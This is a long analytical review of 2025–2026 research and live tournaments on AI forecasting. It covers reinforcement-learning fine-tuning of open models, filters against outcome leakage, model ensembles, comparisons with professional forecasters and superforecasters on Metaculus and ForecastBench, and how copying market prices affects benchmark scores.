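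Mantic trained on about 10,000 questions generated by language models, from August 2024 to December 2025. It ran the research phase once for each question and stored the result, so the evidence never changed during training. The reward was the Brier score, and the algorithm was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Mantic found that the log score made training less stable, perhaps because its penalties have no limit.

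The test used 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's baseline score is a rescaled log score. If $p$ is the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the score is

$$100\,(1+\log_2 p),$$

so that 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right outcome earns 100. Training raised the average from 38.6 to 45.8. To translate an average score $S$ back into a probability, take $2^{S/100-1}$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes. It rose from about 65% to 69%. A forecaster who said 18.8% every time, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, or 58%.

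This score combines calibration and discrimination, and Mantic's post does not separate them. Another study suggests that calibration played a large part in Mantic's 7.2-point gain. When Turtel and colleagues trained the same base model, their best log score improved by 0.046, or 6.6 baseline points, mostly because training removed a bias towards "yes". Applying Platt scaling to Mantic's untrained model would have shown how much training added beyond better calibration.

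The lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too small to rely on with 113 questions. The training data may also have revealed some answers, because they run to December 2025 and the test questions resolved between May and July of that year. The two sets share no questions, but a training question from the autumn could include research that mentions events from the spring. For example, one test question asked whether Haley Stevens would announce a run for the US Senate before May 2025, and any later report on that race would name the candidates. The effect is probably small, because the model was learning to forecast from such reports, not to memorize them. Chandak and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on events up to April 2025 and testing on later ones.

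### Two places out of five

The best forecaster in Mantic's tests was a combination of models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination took two forecasts from the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from the open model Kimi K2.5.

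The fine-tuned model got 40% of the places because it was accurate and because its forecasts differed from the others'. An identity for squared errors shows why both matter. If $\bar p$ is the average of $B$ forecasts $p_b$ and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$(\bar p-y)^2 = \frac1B\sum_b (p_b-y)^2 - \frac1B\sum_b (p_b-\bar p)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the average error of the members, and the second is how much their forecasts differ. If two models give probabilities of 60% and 80% to an event that then happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. If both models had given 70%, averaging would not have reduced the error. Under the log score, too, the average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores.

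GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so mixing them gained at most 0.6 baseline points over the better of the two. Adding the fine-tuned model raised the gain to about 2.7 points, and that model had a weight of 56% in the best three-way mixture.

The fine-tuned model mattered less than its 40% share suggests. When Aitchison and colleagues removed it and chose the best remaining combination, the score fell by only 0.6 points, which changes the typical probability by about 0.3 percentage points. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although Grok had only one place and ranked third by itself. Removing Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could replace the other.

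These figures favour the winning combination somewhat, because Aitchison and colleagues compared all 101 combinations on the same 113 questions they used to report its score. They give no confidence intervals and treat the order of the models' contributions as more reliable than the exact sizes. With differences this small, even the order may be uncertain.

### The limits of fixed research

Mantic also trained gpt-oss-120b without the research or the tools for building a mixture model. That version gained 3 points instead of 7 and never reached the full system's starting score of 38.6 points. The experiment removed two things at once, so it does not show which mattered more. Some later papers attribute the whole difference to research.

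Research is likely to limit the gains, though, because a model trained on fixed summaries can learn to interpret them better but not to find facts they omit. Levy, whose Oxford thesis used short news summaries, returned to the problem in a 2026 essay, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*. Training on prepared summaries helped only up to a point, and that point was higher with longer summaries. Levy then built an imitation of the internet from old versions of Wikipedia, archived web pages and dated news, and trained the open model DeepSeek V3.1 to search it. The essay reports much larger gains on 100 Metaculus questions, enough to beat closed models given the same tools but not the best complete forecasting systems.

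Ye and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly, starting from the same model, GLM-4.5-Air. They trained one version on fixed news passages, using the method behind OpenForecaster, and trained the other to search for itself. On their main test, training on fixed passages worsened the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.765 (on the scale from 0 to 2), while training to search improved it to 0.626. The version trained on fixed passages also made fewer tool calls per forecast, 8.3 compared with 12.4 before training. On a second benchmark, the same training improved the score from 0.612 to 0.583, so training on fixed passages can help. The team was comparing a rival method with its own and may not have tuned both equally well.

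A model that can search the web during training can look up the outcomes of events that have already happened. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training on events that had not happened yet. Every evening the system posed questions that would resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature would fall in a certain range. The model had to search the web at least once and give a probability. The system stored the model's work and calculated the rewards a day later, after collecting the outcomes. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. Outcomes cannot leak in this arrangement, but a question that resolves in three months would not produce a reward until then.

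### Search inside the training loop

In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026), Future Principle used resolved events and tried to filter out the answers. The team started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses only three billion of them for any one token, so it takes little compute to run.

For each question, the model gets a cutoff date and up to ten turns. It can run three web searches, read pages, look up earlier versions of Wikipedia articles and fetch financial data that end at the cutoff. Everything it retrieves passes through three filters:

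1. A blocklist excludes prediction markets and known copies of them.
2. A program drops pages published after the cutoff and deletes lines that mention later facts.
3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku reads each remaining result and decides whether to keep it. It catches pages without a date and indirect hints about the outcome.

Afifi and colleagues tried five models as the final judge. Haiku made no mistakes on their labelled examples, while the other four discarded too much valid evidence. Still, filters cannot remove every effect of events after the cutoff from live search results. As on BTF-2, later events can affect which pages rank highly, and pages also change after publication, so Chandak and colleagues avoided online search altogether.

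A forecast of $p$ for an outcome $y$ earned one minus the Brier score, $1-(p-y)^2$, and failing to submit a forecast earned 0.55. A forecast of 50% always earned 0.75, so a model should answer even when it has no information about the question. Only forecasts more than 67 percentage points from the outcome earned less than 0.55.

The questions came from Polymarket, with cutoffs 7 to 90 days before resolution. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90% at the cutoff, which removed events that traders considered nearly settled. The model trained once on 2,113 questions, and all 265 test questions resolved later.

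Training cut ECE from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised coverage from 79% to about 100%. The untrained model attempted 3.8 searches per question, more than the limit allowed, while the trained model attempted 2.25 and repeated fewer searches after getting empty results.

The improvement in coverage is clear, and the reward explains it. The improvement in ECE is harder to judge because the paper uses ten equal-sized bins of only about 26 questions each. With so few questions per bin, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.07 by chance. The trained model's ECE of 0.128 therefore overstates its miscalibration, and is also rather noisy. Calibration also improved in the paper's other settings. ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.103 in one where the model could not search, so the model can evidently learn much of its calibration without learning anything about how to do research.

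### A lead of 0.002

The paper's main claim is that the trained model outperformed every frontier model tested. The table gives the Brier scores, with 0.25 filled in for missing forecasts. The last column covers questions with a market price between 30% and 70%, which the researchers chose in advance as a separate test.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 undecided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
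| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-35B | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 to 0.319 |

The lead over Opus is 0.002, which amounts to a tie. If the two models' scores on a single question typically differed by 0.15, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.009, more than four times the lead.

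Both models also scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In Murphy's decomposition, the uncertainty term can never exceed 0.25, so a score above that means that miscalibration raised the score by more than resolution lowered it. All five models may have had some information about the events, but they stated their conclusions so confidently that a user would have been better off ignoring them. The paper presents it as an advantage that the trained model costs about 1.1 cents per question and Opus about 24 cents, but a constant forecast of 50% costs nothing.

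Afifi and colleagues point out that the lead over Opus grows to 0.007 on the undecided questions, and argue that training helps most when the answer isn't obvious. But the trained model is even further behind the constant forecast on those questions. A model that had only learned to stay closer to 50% would show the same pattern, since extreme forecasts are most often wrong on these questions. On the other 161 questions, the published averages imply scores of about 0.241 for the trained model and 0.240 for Opus.

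These capable models did badly partly because the questions were hard by design, but traders managed 0.189 on the same questions, and the tools were probably a larger problem. The paper prints two attempts at a question from June 2026 on whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Two of Opus's three searches returned nothing, and the filter rejected the Wikipedia page it tried to read because the page contained a later date. Opus's forecast was 35%. The trained model spent most of its effort on old articles about the 2015 nuclear deal and the 2024 election. Its estimate had gradually fallen to 8% when a search found an April 2026 article about current negotiations, and the estimate then rose to 75%. The model settled on 20% after reading that the talks went through intermediaries. The market price was 11%, and the meeting did not take place.

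So the filters seem to have let through too little evidence rather than too much. Serious leakage would also have produced much better scores. The test compares how well models forecast with three searches and a strict filter, and their ranking could well change with the research that Mantic's agents or FutureSearch's frozen web pages provide.

### What hiding the market price costs

None of the models in the table could see Polymarket's price. Afifi and colleagues also tested them with tools that showed it, and the scores then ranged from 0.186 to 0.215. No model reliably beat the price itself.

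Hiding the price raised the Brier scores of the frontier models by 0.055 to 0.075, and that of the 35-billion-parameter model, trained or untrained, by about 0.04. These increases are several times larger than any effect of training in the paper, and they change the ranking. Subtracting them from the scores in the table gives about 0.21 for the trained model with the price and at most about 0.20 for Opus, so the trained model beats Opus only when the price is hidden.

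One possible reason is that the small model uses the market price less. When tested on the Iran question, it had access to the market tools but never called them. Submitting the market's 11% would have reduced its Brier penalty from 0.04 to 0.01.

Hiding the market price is still a sensible way to study a model's research and judgement, because a model that sees the price can score well by copying it, as entrants to ForecastBench could. It also matches the situation of users whose questions have no market, such as a company wondering whether a supplier will fail. When a market exists, a forecaster that scores 0.254 is of little use to someone who can look up a forecast that scores 0.189.

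### Newer models on the same events

Opus 4.5 was almost a year old when Future Principle's paper appeared. Anthropic had since released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 in May, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Forecasting tests often leave out the newest models for a good reason: their training data may include the outcomes, as Liptay and colleagues found with Opus 4.7. Mantic's questions were from spring 2025, which ruled out many later models for the same reason. But Future Principle's questions were recent enough to test some of these newer models, as another benchmark shows.

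*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Polymarket events from March to May 2026, after both models' training data ended. The Forecast-Dojo collection, released in September, contains 1,568 resolved events and 18.8 million dated news articles. A model forecasts each event as of several dates, usually three to ten, and can search only the articles that existed by each date. Using stored articles avoids the problem with live search rankings, but a wrongly dated article could still leak an outcome.

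The researchers also used it to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, by supervised fine-tuning. A larger open model, Qwen3-235B, forecast the training events using the search tools, and Qwen3-30B learned to imitate the complete transcripts, including the searches, so it received no reward for accurate forecasts. The table compares its results with those of the newer frontier models and of GLM-4.5-Air, which Ye and colleagues later trained by reinforcement learning in the same environment. The Brier scores are on the original scale from 0 to 2.

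| Forecaster | Brier score | Most likely outcome correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.498 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.554 | 56.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.589 | 52.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.626 | 50.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.749 | 42.8 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.924 | 34.8 |

Imitation improved Qwen3-30B's forecasts a great deal, but mostly because the untrained model was so bad at forecasting. It was right more often than chance, yet its Brier score was much worse than equal probabilities would have scored, which means that it was badly overconfident. After training, it scored barely better than equal probabilities. On yes/no questions alone, its score improved from 0.704 to 0.539, still worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

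After training, Qwen3-30B made 3.7 tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4, whereas Future Principle's model searched less. Both improved, so the number of searches is a poor guide to the quality of research. Across the 12 general models in Forecast-Dojo, models that noted down more new evidence improved more as events unfolded (a rank correlation of 0.74). The correlation between improvement and the number of searches was only 0.31.

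After training with outcomes, GLM-4.5-Air matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624 in the same paper. But frontier scores rise quickly, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.07 higher than GLM-4.5-Air in another paper. That gap is approximate because the scores come from separate test runs. Kimi K2.5, which appears in both papers, scored 0.637 in one and 0.663 in the other.

A similar estimate is possible for Mantic. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, estimates that frontier models improve by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's peer score. The peer score uses natural logarithms where the baseline score uses base 2, so Mantic's gain of 7.2 baseline points equals about 5 peer points, or five to six months of progress. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, four months before Mantic's post. At that rate, models released in March would have scored about 5 baseline points higher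 than Gemini, far more than the fine-tuned model's lead. The rate comes from different questions and won't have been steady, but it suggests that developers need to repeat the fine-tuning often on newer base models to stay competitive. Mantic planned to train a larger model next.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for a small model. It avoids back-testing by testing the model, DeepForecaster, in August and September 2026 on events that had not yet happened. DeepForecaster is a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the successor to the model that Future Principle used. During its research it regularly summarizes its evidence and current probabilities, then clears everything else from its context. Its reward comes from another language model rather than from outcomes. That model grades each stage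 of the work on criteria such as the choice of searches, the reliability of the sources and whether the evidence justifies a change in probability.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepForecaster | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |

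These are ordinary Brier scores, and all of them beat 0.25. On the Polymarket questions, DeepForecaster still trailed the human forecasts, which scored 0.134. The general models did not have the summarizing tool, so the comparison with them is uneven. That tool alone improved untrained Qwen's score on the Polymarket questions from 0.221 to 0.193, more than a third of the total gain, and it might have helped GPT-5.5 too. Chai and colleagues also trained a second version with the same grading but a different learning algorithm. It scored 0.176 on ForecastBench, level with Kimi K2.6.

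## What the leading systems in live tournaments are built on

Most comparisons between fine-tuned and general models are back-tests, which use events that have already happened. In a live tournament, forecasters submit probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, so no answer can leak from training data or a search result. Developers also cannot keep adjusting a system until it does well on the test questions.

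*AI forecasting in 2026* gives an example of what can go wrong in a back-test. In 2024 one system's developers reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, slightly better than the crowd's 0.0952. They had applied Platt scaling to the system's forecasts but not to the crowd's, and without it the system scored 0.0999. Some of the news articles the system read may also have been more recent than their dates suggested. Danny Halawi, who led the Berkeley study, reported informally that the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

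Live trading also avoids leakage, but people who lose money are less likely to report their results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. It is hard to tell whether that was skill or luck without knowing how many others tried, whereas a tournament also publishes the losers' scores.

### Professional forecasters against the best bots

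Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom it chooses for their records on its site. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the questions in the bot tournament. They had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. If $p_{\text{bots}}$ and $p_{\text{Pros}}$ are the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, the bots' head-to-head score is

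$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}} .$$

A negative score means the Pros did better. The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is an estimate from the published p-value.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
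| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it 49%. At −0.26, the bots would give it 59.8%. The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the teams may still differ, since the data are compatible with a true lead of five points for either side. The change between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer, because the two intervals are far apart.

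In spring, nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts helps the bot team, but only when the bots are good. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

In the spring scores, bots did better than Pros on numeric questions (+3.5) and worse on yes/no questions (−2.5). These samples are small, and Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, which prevents the bots' worst scores.

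### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster forecast. One-sided tests of equal accuracy with the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar sites.

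In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its main objection is that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on superforecasting found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment had already argued in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure and that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset question to expect.

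The age of the human forecasts matters because the AI systems answer different questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus found that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, while some AI systems had more than 3,000. But Dominus also tested whether the humans' mix of easy and hard market questions had put them at a disadvantage, and found almost no effect. The small sample and the working conditions are therefore the stronger objections. People today would also have better tools. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

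Metaculus's comparison avoids most of these problems, because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots, at about the same time, and can talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had led by a large margin in every comparison. The spring results, published in September, don't support that argument. Good Judgment's remaining argument is that Metaculus's questions resolve within a few months, so they reveal little about long-range forecasts.

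The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from it seem to have appeared by early December.

### How copying a price raises a score

Market questions make up half of the overall ForecastBench score. An entrant that copies the market price it is shown, which is ten days old when forecasts are due, scores 70.9 on these questions. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the August 2026 leaderboard scored no higher than that.

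Without the price, ForecastBench's own test models score about 19 points lower on these questions, so copying would raise their overall scores by almost ten points. At the top of the board in early July, less than two points separated first place from fourth. (The test models also had no access to news, so a system that does its own research would gain less.)

It is hard to tell which entrants copy market prices. One anonymous system in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. But half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree with the market.

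Copying the market price cannot explain Cassi's score of 76.6 on market questions, since even the newer price on the due date would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters, who also saw a price, scored 75.6. In separate tests, both beat the due-date price (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters), but neither result remains significant after correcting for testing 527 forecasters at once. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it was already leading on many of the same questions.

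The scores also drift over time. To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench calculates the score on market questions as

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{C+D}\right),$$

where $C$ is the market's average Brier score, using prices on the due date, and $D$ is the average amount by which an entrant's squared error exceeds the market's. The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points between April and August, although their forecasts and the outcomes were already fixed, because $C$ rose as new questions resolved. Scores from different months are therefore not directly comparable.

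### What the top entries use

The table lists some of the leading entries in 2026. The summer and November rankings come from the results page of FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3* (2026), as of mid-November.

| Entry | Result | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| laertes | 1st of 284 in Metaculus's summer bot tournament | Undisclosed |
| FutureSearch | 2nd of 284 in the same tournament; 19th of 506 on ForecastBench in November | Several agent runs combined |
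| GreeneiBot2 | 1st of 173 in Metaculus's spring bot tournament | Commercial models with several research tools |
| model-4 | 1st on ForecastBench in November | Undisclosed |
| Cassi | Top AI system on ForecastBench in July | Several models in a scaffold |
| Torchcast | Top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary board in July | Its own trained models and commercial ones |
| Foresight-v3 | 4th on ForecastBench in early July | One fine-tuned model |

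Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. The institute credits Cassi's recent progress to better handling of information and better data sources. It does not name the models Cassi uses, and it does not describe the methods behind the xAI and Google DeepMind entries.

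Torchcast told the institute that it combines models it trained itself with commercial ones in a proprietary multi-agent system. Outsiders cannot tell how much its own models contribute. The preliminary leaderboard also covers only dataset questions, where market prices play no part and computers have an advantage in looking up long series of figures.

Foresight-v3, from Lightning Rod Labs, is the best evidence that a fine-tuned model can compete in live tournaments. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that it runs on a single graphics processor and had an overall score of 67.7 in early July, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. The announcement does not explain how the company trained this version or whether it used the market price. On half of the test, a system that stays close to the price could score about as well as a good forecaster. The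 ranking is also out of date. In November, FutureSearch's score of 67.6 ranked only 19th, although drift in the scores makes this comparison rough.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that an earlier 32-billion-parameter Foresight model reached first place on live sports questions in another benchmark, Prophet Arena. Mantic's bot came fourth in Metaculus's spring tournament, but it may not have used the company's fine-tuned model.

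Metaculus's survey of bot makers after the spring tournament gives the clearest information about general models. The ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists, who are unlikely to have trained large models. Of the 33 features Metaculus tested, use of GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with the score (0.42), but none of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

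Bots have also done well against the wider public. In the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, laertes had the highest score of anyone. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AI systems in five of the top ten places on 20 August, including Cassi and Mantic. (He works with Preseen, a company that competes in these tournaments.)

Individual rankings involve a lot of luck, however. FutureSearch's bot entered eleven of Metaculus's two-week tournaments that began between June and October, winning three and coming 17th in another. Metaculus's own agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash according to its name, won a two-week tournament that began in October. None of the top ten bots in the spring tournament had a clear lead over the others.

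### General models with the same research

Tournament bots differ in their scaffolds as well as their models, so their rankings do not show which model forecasts best. Bench to the Future 3, like BTF-2, better separates the model's effect from the scaffold's by giving every model the same saved web pages. Agents forecast 2,015 yes/no questions and 371 numeric ones as of late April or May 2026, though FutureSearch ran the evaluation between June and August. The overall score combines Brier scores with a similar score for numeric forecasts, and each numeric question counts three times as much as a yes/no question.

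| Agent | Reasoning effort | Training data ends | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's ensemble | – | – | 0.116 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | May 2026 | 0.120 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extra high | January 2026 | 0.132 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | April 2026 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | February 2026 | 0.137 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Extra high | About November 2025 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extra high | January 2026 | 0.142 |
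| GLM-5.3 | Not given | About July 2025 | 0.149 |

Opus 5 was significantly better than every other single model. The ensemble, which includes forecasts from Opus 5, beat it by 0.005 in a direct comparison, less than half the 0.011 improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. This suggests that a new model can improve forecasts more than combining several runs, although the ensemble's designer also ran the benchmark.

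The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is less fair, because Astra ran at low reasoning effort. Metaculus's spring tournament included eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much they reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points per question. Astra might therefore close some of the gap at a higher setting.

Opus 5 also had the most recent training data, though FutureSearch found no sign that the data included the outcomes. Its biggest wins were mostly on questions where it gave a low probability to an event that then did not happen by the deadline. Still, a model trained on the spring's news can search more effectively, so part of Opus 5's lead may not reflect better judgement.

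The table includes no fine-tuned forecasters, so FutureSearch's benchmark shows how strong general-purpose systems have become, but not whether a fine-tuned forecaster could beat them under the same conditions.

### The model, the scaffold and further training

Metaculus considers the choice of model the most important decision for a bot maker, since it made the biggest difference to a bot's score in its first four tournaments. Simple bots that gave a frontier model a single prompt finished in the top five in those tournaments, and one running OpenAI's o1 came first at the start of 2025. Metaculus also found that better prompts could not raise a weaker model to the level of a frontier one.

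By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used a frontier model. The *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that scaffolds made a much larger difference by then. The model was still as important, but because nearly everyone used a strong one, rankings depended on other choices. The best single-prompt bot fell to 14th place that autumn and to 18th in spring 2026.

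*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates the gain from a scaffold by comparing the top five bots of autumn 2025 with a simple bot that ran on the same model, GPT-5. The top five scored 5 to 11 more peer points per question than the simple bot. Frontier models improve by 0.9 points a month, so the gain from a good scaffold equals roughly nine months of progress, with a range of about six to twelve. This probably overstates what a typical bot maker could expect, because the five best results out of more than a hundred are partly due to luck.

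A second comparison gives a similar figure. On Metaculus's running leaderboard in May 2026, the best single-prompt model trailed the Pros by about 16 points. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points. The difference of about 11.5 points is at the upper end of the estimate, but the two figures come from different questions, and the top bot may have used a newer model.

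*AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that training can bring an open model close to the previous generation of commercial models, but that no such model had matched the best frontier models of its time. The nearest exception is Mantic's, which matched Gemini 3 Pro in a back-test. That conclusion predates Foresight-v3's result in July, which gives some reason to doubt it, but not a strong one, because the score depends partly on market prices.

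In October 2025, a developer ran a rare live test of fine-tuning, using OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The developer trained it on data from 344 resolved questions, basing 60% of the reward on forecast accuracy and 40% on the quality of the reasoning. The trained model ran in a scaffold with three pairs of agents, each made up of a researcher and a forecaster, and another agent that reconciled their answers. It competed against two of Metaculus's simpler bots, which used o4-mini without the fine-tuning. The table gives average baseline scores, where a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question scores zero.

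| Bot | All 35 questions | 9 numeric questions | 26 yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained o4-mini | 3.2 | 14.6 | −0.7 |
| Ordinary o4-mini | 4.2 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary o4-mini, high effort | 1.8 | – | – |

The training cost $1,670 and took about 35 hours of engineering work, and the result was slightly worse than the ordinary model's. The sample is far too small to rank the three bots, and the scaffold differed as well as the training. The numeric advantage comes from only nine questions.

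One of the trained model's worst mistakes came from relying on authoritative sources, a habit it had learned in training that does not always help. The question was whether the Metaculus crowd would raise its forecast about a tax rule above a certain level within a couple of weeks. The model found several law firms' analyses of the rule and put the probability at 74%, while the ordinary bot put it at 15%. The crowd's forecast did not move. The answer depended on whether other forecasters would notice the analyses. The developer concluded that the money would have been better spent on testing different scaffolds.

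### What a model adds to an existing forecast

When a question already has a market price, a model can help improve the forecast even if it is less accurate than the market. Suppose two kinds of event are equally common, one happening 80% of the time and the other 60%, and the market gives both a 70% chance. A model gives them 60% and 40%. Its forecasts are too low and have a worse Brier score than the market's (0.24 against 0.21), but they correctly give the first kind a higher probability than the second, a difference missing from the market price. Moving the market's forecasts a fifth of the way towards the model's gives 68% and 64%, which improves the Brier score to 0.208.

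Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule. Let $g$ be the existing forecast, $f$ the model's forecast and $y$ the outcome. The best mixture moves $g$ towards $f$ by a fraction

$$\lambda = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(g-y)]}{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]} .$$

The best fraction is positive when the model's forecast tends to be lower than the existing forecast where the existing one is too high, and higher where it is too low. If the model's disagreements are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, the best fraction is zero, however large the disagreements are.

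The researchers tested this on 4,974 resolved questions that already had forecasts from markets, human crowds or statistical models. Four open models from the gpt-oss and Llama families forecast the same questions without seeing the existing forecasts or searching the web. The researchers then used earlier questions to estimate how much weight to give each model for each source. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, 25% worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts (0.076). The combination scored 0.073, a 3.35% improvement over the recalibrated forecasts (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

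The combination improved the Brier score by 0.0037 on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, but by only 0.0004 on questions from Polymarket, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models had a combined weight of 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. Prices in popular markets probably already reflect most of the information in the models' forecasts.

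The models were fairly weak and could not search, so a frontier model that does its own research might add more. But the forecasts were retrospective, so the models may have learned some outcomes in training, although their training data was supposed to end at least a month before each forecast date. On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside, the gain was similar (0.0023), but the interval just included zero.

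Showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved what they could add to it, from 0.0015 to 0.0007 by the researchers' measure. This helps explain why ForecastBench's test models scored worse by adjusting the market price than they would have by copying it. Someone who has a market price and wants a second opinion will probably do better to ask the model without mentioning the price, then combine its forecast with the price, using a weight based on questions that have already resolved.
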